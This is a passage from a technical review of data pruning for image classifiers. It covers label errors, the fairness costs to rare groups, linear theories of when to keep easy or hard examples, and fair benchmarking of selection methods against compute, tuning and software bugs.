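Estimates of p from real data vary widely. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators, who made many mistakes. Its method flagged 20.6% of the examples, and 95.5% of these had wrong labels, so p was below 0.05. Deleting them raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 68.9% to 75.7%, while deleting the same number at random did not change it. People also tend to mislabel pictures that are hard for people. In a similar version of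 CIFAR-10, 62% of the wrong labels were on pictures where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. A model is likely to do worse on such pictures too, which makes it less clear whether to keep or drop the hardest examples.

Whether to keep hard pictures in general is a closer call. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of test pictures that one model got wrong. Of its 5,464 pictures from ImageNet, 32.4% had no correct label, which gives p ≈ 0.68. The best model's accuracy on them was 62.5%, or 70.5% if corrected labels also counted, so p and a are about equal. In a sample of 598 pictures from the whole benchmark, p was about 0.77 and the best model scored 53.0% with corrections, which favours keeping hard pictures. Because these are test pictures, they are only a rough guide to training sets. Weaker models would gain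 more from keeping such examples.

Deleting suspected mistakes can also make a model worse. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used several methods to flag wrong labels in data for predicting which apps Google would remove from its store. No deletion improved the model. Before any deletion, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a removed app above one that stayed, was 0.79. Deleting the small group of apps on which the methods agreed lowered the AUC by 0.0003, and deleting the apps that one method had flagged lowered it by 0.0232. Those apps carried useful information as well as errors. The test set contained the same kinds of error, which may have hidden some benefit of deletion.

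The rule applies when deleting a group of examples from a large dataset without replacing them. In a subset of fixed size, it may still be better to replace a correctly labelled hard example with a more typical one, as in Zheng and colleagues' small subsets.

### Who pays for dropping them

If a rare group makes up 0.1% of test cases, a network that fails on all of them loses at most 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. The errors all fall on the people or objects in that group, and they are visible only when accuracy is measured separately for each class or group.

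Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for smaller groups. Suppose two groups have 50,000 and 10,000 training examples, each with ten classes and 5,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. If a model's memorisation scores can't exceed 0.5, accuracy falls by about 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorisation in a vision transformer trained on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes didn't.

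Filters for label errors can wrongly remove examples from the same groups. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that detectors mistake correctly labelled examples from small classes for label errors. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, helped to separate the two.

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) measured each class's accuracy after pruning. Dyn-Unc, which drops many of both the easiest and hardest examples, gave arguably the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very low. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely, and it cut most from the classes that were hardest for the network. Pruning by EL2N or forgetting score treated classes more evenly, but rarely improved worst-class accuracy much over training on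 the full set.

Their remedy, DRoP, keeps a larger share of the harder classes, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, but it sets the shares by each class's error rate on held-out data instead of its average EL2N. Within each class, it chooses images at random. Training on half of CIFAR-100 chosen this way raised the worst class's accuracy to 45.4%, from 35.8% with the full set, but lowered average accuracy by just under 6 points.

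The trade-off also appears in a two-class problem that Vysogorets and colleagues solved exactly. With equal class sizes, the rule with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easier class and 12.1% of the harder one. Training on twice as many examples of the harder class brings both error rates to 9.1%, which lowers the worst-class error by 3 points but raises the average error by about 0.7.

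Mild pruning does little damage. Sorscher and colleagues kept 80% of ImageNet and found nearly the same accuracy in each class as with the full set, apart from a very small loss in the hardest classes. Vysogorets and colleagues cite an earlier study in which keeping 80–90% of the data, selected by EL2N score, improved accuracy in the weakest classes.

Groups within a class can suffer too. In Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, 95% of the training pictures of each type have the matching background, water or land. A network can therefore score well by using the background, but then it fails on the rare birds shown against the other background. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, pruned ten datasets with misleading patterns like this, keeping equal shares of each class. The table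 gives worst-group accuracy (%) for five of them, with 40% of the data kept and EL2N as the difficulty score.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Middle | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 50.5 | 30.2 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 58.6 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 43.2 |
| CelebA hair colour | 58.9 | 38.3 | 68.9 | 79.0 |

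Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Keeping the easiest examples usually gave the worst results, because they mostly follow the misleading pattern. CelebA is a clear exception, so a high difficulty score doesn't always identify the group that needs protection.

In very small subsets, the hardest examples lost their advantage over random ones, even though they included more examples from the rare groups. To check whether the mix of groups was the cause, Dharmasiri and colleagues chose the same number of examples from every group. Choosing the hardest examples within each group still gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. When only 2% or 5% of Waterbirds was kept, leaving out the hardest 3% of the training set and then choosing the next hardest improved worst-group accuracy.

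## Why does the best choice change with the amount and quality of data?

For image data, the best training examples to keep are easier ones when the subset is smaller or when more labels are wrong. Theorists have reproduced both effects in linear classifiers, which are simple enough that the test error can be calculated exactly. In these models, hard examples are points close to the decision boundary and easy examples are points far from it.

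### A teacher and a student

Sorscher and colleagues analysed the perceptron, the one-layer classifier whose margin is y(J · x). Each input x is a list of N random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed set of weights T, called the teacher, gives each input the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of T · x, so every label is correct. The pruning procedure resembles the one for neural networks:

1. Train a perceptron, called the probe, for a short time on all P examples.
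2. Compute each example's margin with the probe's weights.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, either those with the smallest margins or those with the largest.
4. Train a new perceptron, called the student, on the kept examples, choosing the weights that separate the two labels by the widest margin.

The student's test error depends only on the angle between its weights and the teacher's:

test error = angle / 180°

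The two boundaries classify a point differently only if it lies between them. If the student's boundary is 18° off, a tenth of random points lie there, so the error is 10%.

Whether a dataset is large or small depends on the number of weights the student has to learn. A thousand examples are plenty for 10 weights and very few for 10,000. The theory therefore measures data by α, the number of examples divided by the number of weights, N.

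Sorscher and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate the error for very large N, and simulations with N = 200 matched the results closely. They first assumed that the probe ranks the examples perfectly. With a small starting set, keeping the hardest examples was worse than keeping either a random subset or the easiest examples. With a large starting set, keeping the hardest was much better than keeping a random subset.

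Each point has one useful coordinate, its position along the teacher's direction, and N − 1 irrelevant ones. A hard point's useful coordinate is close to zero, so a student trained on only a few hard points mostly fits random variation in the irrelevant coordinates. Easy points have a large useful coordinate, so the student can learn from them roughly where the boundary runs. After that, it classifies easy points correctly, and only hard points can correct the remaining error.

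### Why random examples become less useful

Each new example rules out the students that get its label wrong, leaving those that agree with every label so far. The first random example rules out half of the students. But if the remaining students are all within 1.8° of one another, any two of them disagree about at most 1% of random points, so most new examples rule out almost none.

Sorscher and colleagues measure this with the information gain, the amount by which one more example lowers the logarithm of the volume of remaining students. Halving the volume is a gain of 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For random examples, both the gain and the test error fall in proportion to 1/α, so halving the error takes twice as much data. This is a power law, and the error of real networks often follows a slower one. Sorscher and colleagues give an example in which going from 3% to 2% error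 might take ten times as much data.

Hard examples lie near the teacher's boundary, where the remaining students still disagree. With a perfect ranking and a growing pool to choose from, the gain levels off at 1 nat per kept example instead of falling to zero, so each kept example shrinks the volume of remaining students by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The volume of students within a small angle of the teacher is roughly proportional to that angle to the power N, so N more examples cut the error by a factor of about 2.7, however small it already is. A student with 100N random examples needs another 100N to halve its error, while a student trained on examples selected this way needs about 0.7N. This is why Sorscher and colleagues say that pruning can turn a power law into at least an exponential one.

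The faster curve requires deleting a larger fraction of the pool as the pool grows. If that fraction stays fixed, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the 1/α law. The method therefore saves training compute, but not the work of collecting the examples it discards.

### The limit set by an imperfect score

In practice the probe is some angle θ away from the teacher, and the points closest to the probe's boundary are not the closest to the teacher's. Let x₀ be a point's coordinate along the probe's direction and x₁ its coordinate at right angles to this, in the plane that contains both sets of weights. The point's distance from the teacher's boundary is

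x₀ cos θ + x₁ sin θ

Keeping ever harder examples drives x₀ to zero but leaves x₁ unchanged, so the typical distance from the kept examples to the true boundary never falls below about sin θ, however harsh the pruning. This limit is 0.17 standard deviations for θ = 10° and 0.34 for θ = 20°.

Sorscher and colleagues calculated the fraction of data below which further pruning stops helping when data is abundant. This limit is 24% for a probe 10° off and 46% for a probe 20° off. Both probes are fairly good, with test errors of 5.6% and 11.1%. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the angle, and below it the error goes back to a power law.

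Signs of the same limit also appeared on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. When the network that supplied the EL2N scores had trained for only 4 epochs, test error after pruning didn't fall faster than a power law. The limit did not appear when that network had trained for 40 epochs.

### Do neural networks show the same switch?

Sorscher and colleagues tested the switch from easy to hard by training a ResNet18 on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10, ranking pictures by EL2N and varying the size of the starting set. As in the perceptron, keeping the easiest pictures was better when data was scarce, and keeping the hardest was better when it was abundant. They suggest that earlier pruning studies missed this because those studies started from large datasets. The result also agrees with Choi and colleagues' window table, where the easiest pictures beat the hardest only in the smallest subsets.

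If the amount of data matters only relative to what the model still has to learn, a network that has already learnt useful features should tolerate much harsher pruning. Sorscher and colleagues found this with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Fine-tuning it on 10% of CIFAR-10, selected by EL2N, matched or beat fine-tuning on the whole dataset. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, error also fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger starting sets more heavily.

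### The switch in a formula

Choi and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which gives formulas simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has d random coordinates, scaled so that its total length is about 1. Its label is the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, and the other coordinates are irrelevant. An example is harder the closer x₁ is to zero. The learner gets m examples, half with each label, and finds the weights w that minimise the squared difference between w · x and the label. The first weight is the only useful one, and it is approximately

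Σ|x₁|, when m is far below √(d / ln d)

Σ|x₁| / Σx₁², when m is far above d² ln d

where the sums run over the kept examples. With few examples in many dimensions, the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. Adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, then fits every label, because each input's product with itself is about 1 and its product with any other is about 0. The first coordinate of this sum is Σ|x₁|. With many examples, the irrelevant coordinates average out, and what remains is fitting a straight line to the labels as x₁ varies. The slope of that line is the second formula.

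Suppose, in invented units, that we can keep either ten examples with |x₁| = 2 or ten with |x₁| = 0.5.

| Formula | Ten easy examples (2) | Ten hard examples (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples: Σ\|x₁\| | 20 | 5 |
| Many examples: Σ\|x₁\| / Σx₁² | 20 / 40 = 0.5 | 5 / 2.5 = 2 |

In the first case, easy examples give a useful weight four times larger than hard examples do. In the second, hard examples give the larger weight, by the same factor. Ten examples is a small number, but the second formula gives the same answers for ten thousand.

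Choi and colleagues treat a larger useful weight as a better solution. This is a shortcut, because the test error depends on the useful weight compared with the irrelevant ones:

tan(angle) = combined length of the irrelevant weights / useful weight

With few examples, the irrelevant weights have a combined length of about √m whichever examples we keep, so the shortcut of comparing only the useful weight works. With many examples, that length depends on how well a straight line fits the labels of the kept examples, so we have to compare it too.

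When d = 1,000, the theorem's first formula also applies only with far fewer than 12 examples, and its second only with far more than 7 million. Choi and colleagues attribute this gap to loose analysis and conjecture that the switch happens when m is about the same size as d, which their simulations support. The switch would then depend on the number of examples per dimension, as in the perceptron theory.

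### When the labels are imperfect

Both theories assume correct labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) drops this assumption. Its model has three sets of weights. The true weights determine the correct labels at test time, the labeller's weights determine the training labels, and the pruner's weights are used to measure how far each point is from the boundary. The labeller's quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true weights, so 1 is perfect. The pruner's quality, ρ\*, is defined the same way. A labeller 20° off has ρ = 0.94 and gets 11% of labels wrong.

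These mistakes are not spread evenly. The labeller's boundary is a tilted copy of the true one, and its labels are wrong only in the wedge between the two. A point far from the true boundary is in the wedge only if it also lies a long way out to the side. For a labeller tilted by θ,

chance of a wrong label at distance t = Φ(−t / tan θ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value, and distances are in standard deviations. For a tilt of 20° this gives:

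| Distance from the true boundary | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | almost 0 |

The hardest tenth of the points then has 43% wrong labels, and the easiest half has about 0.5%. Most of the image experiments used random label flips, which would be equally common at every distance.

Dohmatob and colleagues proved which examples to keep for a given share of the data, when the choice depends only on a point's distance from the pruner's boundary:

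- If the labeller and the pruner are both excellent, keep the hardest.
- If the labeller is poor but the pruner is excellent, keep the easiest.

The theorem applies to a linear model with squared loss, no regularisation and unlimited data per dimension. It doesn't cover what to do with a poor pruner.

With unlimited data, a student that trains on everything learns the labeller's tilt and so has the same 11% error. If it trains on only the easiest tenth, almost every label is right and the kept points lie far out on either side of the pruner's boundary, so the student learns almost exactly the pruner's direction. This works very well when the pruner is accurate. When the labels are better than the pruner, however, keeping easy points gives the student a worse direction than the labels would, which is a reason to keep hard points instead. If both were perfect, any choice would reach zero error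 with unlimited data, so the first result only matters when both are close to perfect.

### Simulations and ImageNet

Dohmatob and colleagues also derived formulas for limited data and compared them with simulations. Across 15 settings with 200 dimensions, the predicted error was within 2% of the simulated one on average, in relative terms. They then plotted the test error against the share kept for four combinations of data and labeller, keeping either the hardest examples or a random subset. The lowest error came from:

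| | Accurate labeller | Inaccurate labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Keeping everything | Keeping everything |
| Much data | Keeping a small, hard subset | Keeping everything |

Keeping only the hardest examples therefore helps only when data is plentiful and the labels are good. The bottom right cell doesn't contradict the theorem, because the comparison didn't include keeping the easiest examples.

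In the bottom left cell, a subset beats the full dataset even though no labels are wrong. Part of the reason may be the squared loss, which penalises any output that differs from the label, even when the point is far on the correct side of the boundary. These penalties distort the weights, and training on a subset of hard points avoids them. Other losses, such as the cross-entropy loss usually used for image classifiers, don't penalise confident correct answers, so this gain may not carry over to them.

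Dohmatob and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images from ImageNet, using another model to label the images and rank them by difficulty. They varied that model's quality by changing how many images it had trained on. When it had trained on 160,000 images, keeping the easiest examples worked better than keeping the hardest. When it had trained on 1.2 million, keeping the hardest worked better, and came close to training on the true labels. They used the same number of weight updates for every dataset size.

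This matches the direction the theory predicts, but two things change at once, because a model that has seen more pictures both labels and prunes better. The same model did both jobs, so the pruner was never more reliable than the labels, whereas the keep-easy result assumes an excellent pruner and a poor labeller.

They also repeated the process over several rounds, training each new model on labels from the previous one. Accuracy declined from round to round when the models trained on all the pictures, a problem called model collapse, but stayed stable when each round used only hard examples with valid labels. Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to interpret results from fine-tuning language models on maths problems.

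### Scoring and training on the same data

In practice, people usually score examples with a model trained on those same examples. The theories above instead assume that a scoring model is already available from elsewhere. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, calculated the test error for two training runs on the same dataset, where the first model's outputs determine which examples the second one uses. Because the first model has already adapted to every example it scores, their formulas include a correction term. The formulas hold for linear models with many kinds of loss, when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

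In one example of label noise, Cui and Lu take two overlapping clouds of points, whose centres lie 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the boundary, and flip 20% of the labels at random. They train a classifier on all the points, discard those it gets wrong, and train a second classifier on the rest. The second classifier is more accurate.

This filtering helps even though many of the discarded points have correct labels. The clouds overlap, so even the best possible classifier puts 21% of points in the wrong cloud. If it did the filtering, it would discard about 33% of the data, and just over half of that would be correctly labelled points on the wrong side of the boundary. But the share of wrong labels would fall from 20% to about 6% in the remaining data. A real first classifier would filter less well because it would have trained on the noisy labels.

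Cui and Lu describe this kind of pruning as a form of regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Both classifiers had a standard penalty on large weights, but its strength was fixed. Tuning it better might give the first classifier some or all of the same gain without removing any examples. Cui and Lu note that most earlier theoretical work has the same limitation, and that nobody has yet properly studied whether pruning still helps when the penalty is tuned.

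The result was similar without flipped labels. On the same kind of overlapping clouds, training only on the points far from the first classifier's boundary could work better than training on all of them. Far points show most clearly where the centres of the clouds are.

Most of their paper is about a related problem, active learning, in which labels cost money and the researcher has to choose which points to label. Some of the labelling budget has to go on random points to train the scoring model, which then picks the rest. With too few random points the model picks uninformative ones, and with too many, little budget remains for the points it picks. Test error therefore follows a U-shape, with its lowest point at a split in between, and Cui and Lu found the same pattern when the task was diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

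This also weakens the advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce. Cui and Lu tested selection with one unlabelled point per dimension. When they used the true boundary to choose points, those far from it worked better than those near it. When they had to train the scoring model from the same small budget, the far points were consistently worse. The final classifier learns the scoring model's direction from such points, including its mistakes.

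### What would produce a middle band?

Most of these theories favour one end of the range, whereas the best subsets of CIFAR-10 often lie in between. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that when the target is a number instead of a class, there is always an optimal rule that keeps only the points nearest to the pruner's boundary, only the farthest, or both. But for a given share kept, only the average squared distance of the kept points matters, so a middle band with the same average does equally well. Cui and Lu also found a case in active learning where a mixture of near and far points beat either kind alone.

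Sorscher and colleagues calculated the best window of distances in the perceptron theory. As the number of kept examples grows, this window moves from the easiest points, through intermediate ones, to the hardest. All labels in this model are correct, so a middle band being best doesn't by itself show that the hardest examples are mislabelled. Sorscher and colleagues also found that if distances can be chosen freely, it is best to put every kept example at the same distance. The student can then recover the teacher exactly from any number of examples, but only if the pool to choose from is infinitely large.

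A tilted labeller can produce a middle band too, if data is limited. Take linear regression with a pool of 100 examples per dimension, and keep 10 per dimension using a pruner that knows the true boundary. The approximate test errors, worked out from the formula for tan(angle), are:

| Examples kept | Wrong labels, tilt of 5° | Error, perfect labeller | Error, tilt of 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 25% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
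| Second-hardest tenth | 2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Third-hardest tenth | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Easiest tenth | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random tenth | 2.8% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| All the data | 2.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |

With perfect labels, the three hardest tenths are about equally good. A tilt of 5° makes the hardest tenth much worse but barely affects the third-hardest, which becomes the best choice of those in the table. The hardest points determine the boundary's position more precisely than easy points do, but their labels are less reliable. With unlimited data, the imprecision of easy points would no longer matter, and by the theorem the easiest tenth would be the best choice. It would be only slightly better than the third-hardest tenth, where very few labels are wrong.

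A rule that keeps hard examples can also end up keeping a middle band when the difficulty score uses labels. The theories measure difficulty as distance from the boundary, ignoring the label. EL2N uses the label, so a typical dog labelled "cat" is easy by distance but ranks among the hardest pictures. If 10% of a dataset has random wrong labels like this, a rule that keeps hard pictures with correct labels would select a band starting about 10% of the way down the EL2N ranking from the hardest end. Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a rule like this, which keeps a point only if the pruner agrees with its label and its distance is in the chosen range.

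These causes should have different effects as the subset grows. If scarce data is the cause, the best band should extend to the hardest examples once enough data remains, as it did on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. If wrong labels are the cause, the best subset should still leave out the hardest examples however much data remains, as it did when experimenters added label noise.

The linear theories don't explain one result on images well. In the perceptron and in Choi and colleagues' regression, keeping the easiest examples should beat random selection when data is scarce. But on CIFAR-10, the easiest pictures did worse than a random subset at every size Choi and colleagues reported, even with 5,000 pictures. The likely reason is that easy points in the linear models are all far from the boundary but differ at random in every other direction, while the easiest photographs of a class mostly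 resemble one another, so they cover few of the ways in which new pictures vary. An image network also has to learn its features from the subset, while a linear model is given them.

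## Does the gain survive a fair comparison?

On image datasets, a well-chosen subset often beat a random subset by several points, but it rarely beat the full dataset unless experimenters had added wrong labels. Both results depend on how long the networks trained, how many settings the researchers tried, and whether they counted the time spent scoring examples.

### Equal updates or equal epochs

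Zheng and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 network for 40,000 weight updates of 256 pictures each, whatever the size of the subset. They could instead have fixed the number of epochs, for example at 200.

| Share kept | Pictures | Epochs in 40,000 updates | Updates in 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 205 | 39,063 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 410 | 19,531 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2,048 | 3,906 |

If training on the 10% subset uses as many updates as training on the full set, it takes just as long, so pruning saves storage but no compute. If it uses the same number of epochs instead, training takes a tenth of the time, but the network may lose accuracy just because it gets so few updates.

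Extra passes help small subsets. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, trained a ResNet18 on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, and got 72.66% accuracy after 200 epochs and 74.63% after 400. Zheng and colleagues got 79.04% after 2,048 epochs on a random tenth, though with a different training recipe. Extra passes could explain why a subset matches or beats the full set, but not why a chosen subset beats a random one of the same size, because both get them.

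Sorscher and colleagues tested this on ImageNet after deleting 20% of the images. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The full set gave 90.85%. The pruned set gave 90.20% with the same number of epochs and 90.50% with the same number of updates, which required extra passes over the smaller set. Its best result, 90.56%, came from a run with about 92% of the full run's updates. Extra passes therefore didn't lift the pruned set above the full set. Even the small gain from them is doubtful, because the equal-epoch experiment appears twice more in the paper, with 90.56% for one run and 90.10% as the average of four.

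Deeper cuts reduce accuracy more. Moser and colleagues trained for 200 epochs at every subset size on ImageNet. Training on the most-forgotten half gave 65.06% top-1 accuracy, against 69.52% for the full set. The network trained on half the data made only half as many updates, but this probably explains less than half of the 4.5-point loss, because when Liu and Han cut training on the full ImageNet set from 90 epochs to 44, accuracy fell by only about 1.7 points, from 67.82% to 66.17%.

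### Drawing a new random subset every epoch

If the aim is to save compute, the subset can change during training. Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, drew a new random subset for each epoch. In one version, no picture comes up again until the network has seen all the others. With a tenth of the data per epoch, 200 of these short epochs are then the same as 20 epochs on the full set.

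A shorter run needs its own step-size schedule, because the step size normally shrinks towards zero by the end of training. Stopping an ordinary CIFAR-10 run after a tenth of its updates gave 83.9% accuracy. With the same number of updates, shrinking the step size ten times as fast gave 91.7%. CCS, Zheng and colleagues' method, reached 85.7% by training on a fixed tenth of the data for as many updates as a full run.

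Okanovic and colleagues also tested the pruning scores with a new subset each epoch. In one variant, they turned the scores into probabilities and sampled from them. In another, they rescored every picture after each epoch and kept the hardest. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) by the share of the data used per epoch. GraNd is Paul and colleagues' gradient-length score.

| Subset for each epoch | 5% | 10% | 30% |
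|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| Drawn with GraNd probabilities | 86.2 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Drawn with forgetting probabilities | 81.9 | 88.3 | 94.0 |
| Hardest by GraNd, rescored | 15.5 | 24.1 | 75.2 |
| Hardest by forgetting, rescored | 28.7 | 40.7 | 78.8 |

At 30%, the difference between GraNd and random sampling is about as large as the variation between runs. At 5% and 10%, random sampling does best. So the scores add little or nothing when training can cover the whole dataset. Keeping the hardest pictures still fails badly even though the subset can change every epoch, perhaps because training keeps returning to pictures the network can't learn.

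Repeated sampling is a fair baseline when the goal is to save training time, but it doesn't help someone who needs a smaller dataset, because it uses all 50,000 pictures. It also doesn't remove wrong labels. With 30% of the labels wrong and 10% of the data used per epoch, it reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the next-best method that Okanovic and colleagues tried. Choi and colleagues' window of 5,000 pictures reached 80.58% with 40% of the labels wrong. The training recipes differ, but the window did better despite the heavier noise, so the gain from leaving out mislabelled pictures seems to survive this comparison.

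### Ten scores on ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues compared ten difficulty scores on ImageNet by training a ResNet50 on the hardest examples under each. Besides EL2N, forgetting, memorisation and influence, they used these:

- **Failure count** is the number of networks, out of ten different ones, that misclassify the picture.
- **Ensemble uncertainty** measures how unsure a group of trained networks is about the picture.
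- **Class prototype** is the distance between the picture's features and the average for its class.
- **Cluster prototype** is the distance to the nearest of 1,000 cluster centres, found without using any labels.

The table gives top-5 accuracy (%).

| Score | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 90.66 | 89.03 |
| Class prototype | 90.53 | 88.93 |
| Cluster prototype | 90.47 | 88.55 |
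| Ensemble uncertainty | 90.31 | 89.36 |
| EL2N, one network | 90.31 | 88.48 |
| Influence, summed | 90.22 | 88.08 |
| Forgetting | 90.12 | 89.11 |
| Random subset | 89.88 | 88.21 |
| Influence, largest | 89.80 | 88.06 |
| EL2N, 20 networks | 89.70 | 88.67 |
| Failure count | 89.06 | 88.48 |

No score beat the full set's 90.85% accuracy at any subset size. Retraining the same network from different random weights mostly gives results within 0.54 points of the average. By that standard, five of the ten scores matched the full set with 80% of the data, and three did worse than random selection. Many of these differences are too small to rank the scores reliably. For example, EL2N averaged over 20 networks did better with 70% of the data (90.35%) than with 80% (89.70%). Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is harder to prune than other datasets because its creators had already filtered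 out uninformative pictures.

The benchmark kept the hardest examples, so it tests the removal of easy ones and doesn't show whether dropping both ends would do better.

Deleting pictures by any of the ten scores also made class sizes more unequal. Sorscher and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs of classes and averaging the size of the smaller class as a share of the larger. The balance worsened whether they deleted easy or hard pictures, because some classes had nearly all low scores and others nearly all high ones. A single cutoff therefore removes far more pictures from some classes than from others, and may also harm rare groups.

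Their remedy keeps at least half the pictures in each class that would remain if every class lost the same share. If every class kept 80%, a class of 1,300 pictures would keep 1,040, so the method keeps at least 520. The benchmark results above include this correction, and accuracy was lower without it. A score that ranks pictures well within each class can therefore look bad because it unbalances the classes.

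### A result that came from a software bug

The score that Paul and colleagues had tried on untrained networks, in the result they later withdrew, was GraNd. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that the score mostly measured the size of the input. For a linear classifier with a softmax output, the length of an example's gradient is

gradient length = ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖

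where x is the list of pixel values, p the predicted probabilities and y the label vector. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so ‖p − y‖ is about √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) = 0.95 for every picture. The score then ranks pictures by ‖x‖ alone, which needs no network to compute. Kirsch found a strong correlation between the two rankings in three implementations of deeper networks too.

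In Kirsch's experiments, neither GraNd computed before training nor the input norm ‖x‖ beat random pruning. If GraNd had worked at that stage, ‖x‖ would have been a pruning score that took very little compute. EL2N did beat random pruning, as did GraNd when Kirsch computed it after some training.

Paul and colleagues could still get their original result with an old version of the software, which helped Kirsch find the cause. Their code used Flax, a neural-network library, to load the network saved at step 0. Flax tested whether the step number was true, and Python treats zero as false, so Flax loaded the latest saved network instead. The supposedly untrained networks had therefore already been trained. Flax's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and hadn't rerun their experiments.

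The corrected paper by Paul and colleagues replaces their 2021 NeurIPS version and keeps the results for scores computed after a few epochs. The best window on CIFAR-10 comes from EL2N scores computed after 10 epochs, so the bug doesn't undermine it.

### Tuning and chance

A difficulty window requires choosing a start and an end, and CCS requires choosing a cutoff. Paul and colleagues recommend choosing the window with a validation set, which is data held out for tuning, and warn against excluding hard examples without one. When Choi and colleagues chose windows without the test set, accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, but most of the advantage over random selection disappeared on a tenth of ImageNet.

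Trying many settings also inflates the best result by chance. Suppose ten windows are equally good and the accuracy of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as it did for Choi and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 window with 30% of the data kept. The best of the ten will look about 1.8 points better than average. With the standard deviation of 0.08 points that they found when keeping 90% of CIFAR-10, the inflation would be only about 0.1 points. Tuning can therefore explain small gains over the full set, but not the gains of 9 to 17 points seen when many labels are wrong.

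Reporting a network's highest test accuracy during training, instead of its final accuracy, also uses the test set to make a choice, but Liu and Han found that this added only about 0.1 points on average. Training settings can matter far more. Training on a random half of CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs gave 81.80% accuracy at their standard initial step size and 87.77% at half that size, in a single run. If researchers tune such a setting for the pruned set but not for the baselines, they could report a gain that has nothing to do with the choice of examples.

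Coding errors can have effects of a similar size. Liu and Han fixed nine bugs in DeepCore, a widely used collection of selection methods. One bug affected herding, which adds pictures one at a time to bring the subset's average features close to those of the whole class. The code picked the farthest picture at each step instead of the nearest. Correcting this raised accuracy from 66.36% to 72.24% when training on 10% of CIFAR-10.

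Comparing results from different papers is also risky. Liu and Han point out that Zheng's and Maharana's teams report full-set accuracies on ImageNet that differ by 0.44 points, although Maharana and colleagues say they used the same settings. That gap is larger than many of the reported differences in accuracy between pruned sets and the full set.

### Counting the time spent on scoring

Most scores require training at least one network on all the data before pruning begins. Okanovic and colleagues found that the fastest method they tested on ImageNet took about 250 minutes to choose a subset. Training then took 400 minutes on 10% of the data and 40 minutes on 1%, so choosing the smaller subset took longer than training on it.

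Liu and Han added up scoring and training time for 11 selection methods. The table shows what these methods achieved on ImageNet in about 17 hours with a ResNet18.

| Training data | Epochs | Hours on selection | Total hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0 | 17.1 | 66.17% |
| Random 70%, equal classes | 63 | 0 | 17.4 | 65.83% |
| Half, by herding | 59 | 5.5 | 17.3 | 64.12% |
| Half, by *Moderate Coreset* | 62 | 5.0 | 17.4 | 63.98% |
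| Half, most forgotten | 64 | 4.6 | 17.4 | 63.24% |
| Half, highest EL2N | 40 | 9.1 | 17.1 | 61.30% |

Training on the full dataset for fewer epochs did best. The EL2N result may understate how well that score works, because Liu and Han computed it after one epoch instead of the 10 or 20 that Paul and colleagues used.

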